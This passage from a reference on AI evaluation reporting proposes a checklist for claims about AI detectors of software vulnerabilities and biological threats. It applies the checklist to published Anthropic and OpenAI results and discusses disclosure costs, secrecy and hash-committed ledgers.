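NIST AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. This distinction is useful because the second figure is more uncertain. But its statistical methods help only if the benchmark resembles a random sample of that population. If a benchmark contains only obvious flaws, no statistical model can be used to estimate from it how well a detector finds subtle ones.

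### A proposed list

The following list is this reference's own proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. It is based partly on STARD and STREAM and adds the information readers need to judge a detector of rare flaws or threats. The first nine items apply to both cybersecurity and biology.

1. The claim, the target population, and a result that would have refuted the claim. "Finds 90% of flaws" could refer to isolated functions or to an entire operating system.
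2. Who or what found the positive cases, and when. A model scores 100% on a test set made from its own findings, and it may remember cases that are older than its training cut-off.
3. How the evaluators chose the harmless cases. A detector can raise far more false alarms on recently repaired functions than on ordinary code.
4. What the detector received, including any hints. As Semgrep's tests showed, the same model can look almost perfect on a single function and almost useless on the whole file.
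5. All four counts in the two-by-two table, for each kind of case. Readers can then calculate any measure they want and adjust the mix of cases. If a count is unknown, the report should state that.
6. Predictive value at several stated prevalences, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, because nobody knows the true one.
7. Who checked the findings, by what standard, and whether they knew the detector's verdict. Curl's maintainers agreed that most of the November reports described real problems, but accepted few as vulnerabilities.
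8. How many flagged and cleared items nobody checked, and how the evaluators chose the ones they did check. Without this, a reader cannot correct for partial verification.
9. The number of attempts per case and the total cost, including failed runs. A flaw that a model finds in 8% of runs and one that it finds every time can both appear as "found".

Cyber reports need three more items. The first is the maintainers' verdicts, listed separately from those of outside reviewers, with the number still pending. The second is the number of duplicates, with flaws that someone else had already reported counted separately from repeats within the detector's own findings. Previously reported flaws show that the detector can recognise real flaws, but repeats only inflate the count. The third is how many findings led to a crash, how many led to a working exploit, and whether the program's usual defences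 were on at the time.

A biology report on a screening tool should give separate results for listed and novel threats, and state whether anyone has shown that the novel ones work. It should also give the rate of false alarms on ordinary orders. A report on a chatbot filter should give the same rate for ordinary requests, with a separate figure for requests from biologists. Any report that makes claims about what a model could help someone do should give the results of hands-on work or state that nobody has tested those claims.

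Some details should stay private, including the location of unpatched flaws, exploit code, sequences that evade screening, and most questions about weapons. A supplier might also withhold the miss rate of a particular screening tool, since a malicious customer could use it to choose where to order. Total counts, sampling methods and the identity of the reviewers rarely carry such risks.

### Two published claims

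The table applies the list to Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were valid and to OpenAI's report of o3's score on the VCT. The marks cover only the page or report that made each claim. The marks for o3 draw on the assessment by Reed and colleagues.

| Item | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and population | Partly: 680 projects received reports, but no total for projects searched | Partly: names the skill, but no result that would refute the conclusion |
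| 2. Source of cases | Partly: Claude models, with no breakdown by model | Partly: questions from SecureBio, with no example |
| 3. Harmless cases | Missing | Does not apply, though expert scores give a comparison |
| 4. Scope and hints | Missing | Partly: the answer format, but not full details of prompts and tools |
| 5. Counts | Partly: 6,009 valid and 367 not, all among flagged items | Partly: a score, with no labelled confidence interval |
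| 6. Predictive value | Partly: for reviewed findings only | Does not apply |
| 7. Checkers and standard | Reported: six outside firms, with a definition of "valid" | Partly: multiple choice, so an answer key decides |
| 8. Unchecked items | Partly: 31,590 candidates without outside review, but nothing on cleared code | Does not apply |
| 9. Attempts and cost | Missing | Missing |
| Maintainers' verdicts | Partly: 3,635 responses and 629 patches, but no total for rejections | – |
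| Duplicates | Partly: Anthropic marks them in its ledger, but the 94.2% includes them | – |
| Exploit confirmation | Partly: firms reproduce each issue, but no total for working exploits | – |
| Novel threats and ordinary traffic | – | Does not apply |
| Hands-on outcomes | – | Missing: the test is written |

Anthropic could add several missing details from records it presumably has, including the number of runs, their cost and the projects searched. Carlini and colleagues have already described elsewhere how Mythos searches a project, so adding the scope would take a few sentences. Adding the missing harmless cases would require new work, because someone would have to review a sample of the code that the models cleared.

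The list suits a claim about DNA screening better than it suits o3's score, because a question set is not a detector. For example, Baum and colleagues' results for SecureDNA could fill in several rows, with the unmatched sequences as the main gap.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Most of the proposed items ask for facts that an evaluator already knows, so reporting them should take little extra work. For example, a company could satisfy item 8 by checking thousands of cleared functions, which is a lot of work, or by simply stating that nobody checked them. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* similarly argues that reporting could improve substantially with "relatively little effort", though it would spread that effort among researchers, journals, reviewers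 and funders. Companies may still object to the length, which *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* mentions as a possible barrier to the use of STARD-AI.

Secrecy is a stronger objection, since outsiders can't check what a company withholds. STREAM proposes that companies give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which provides a statement for the report. Companies can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

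Anthropic's ledger is another solution for software flaws. The company records each finding in a file, including the project, the flaw's location and the severity ratings. It then publishes the file's hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. After the disclosure deadline, Anthropic releases the file, and anyone can check that its hash matches the published one. The ledger had 7,349 entries in early November.

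A hash shows that the company has not rewritten a finding since publishing the hash, but not that the finding is real or that the company listed everything it found. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Still, evaluators testing a detector on a frozen release could use the same method by publishing a hash of the complete list of flagged functions at the start.

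Reports need to be quick to produce because companies often test models shortly before releasing them. McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases in which staff had only hours or days to interpret the results, and STREAM includes a criterion on how much time they had. The source of the cases, the choice of controls and the checking standard are part of the test, so evaluators can describe them once and reuse the text for each new model, updating only the results, settings and cost. Hands-on trials take too long to repeat for every release, so a report may have to cite a trial of an older model and name that model.

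A bigger difficulty is that candour can make a company look worse. OpenAI announced that Aardvark had 92% recall but gave few details of the test, whereas AISLE disclosed that it had picked a favourable OpenSSL example. OpenAI's figure might well impress a casual reader more, although AISLE gave more of the information needed to judge its result.

A voluntary list is unlikely to improve reporting much. STARD had the support of many medical journals, which can refuse to publish a paper, and reporting still improved only slightly. AI companies publish their own model reports and announcements, so no editor can reject them. Pressure would have to come from regulators, or from customers who refuse to buy a scanner until they have seen its false alarms and unchecked findings.
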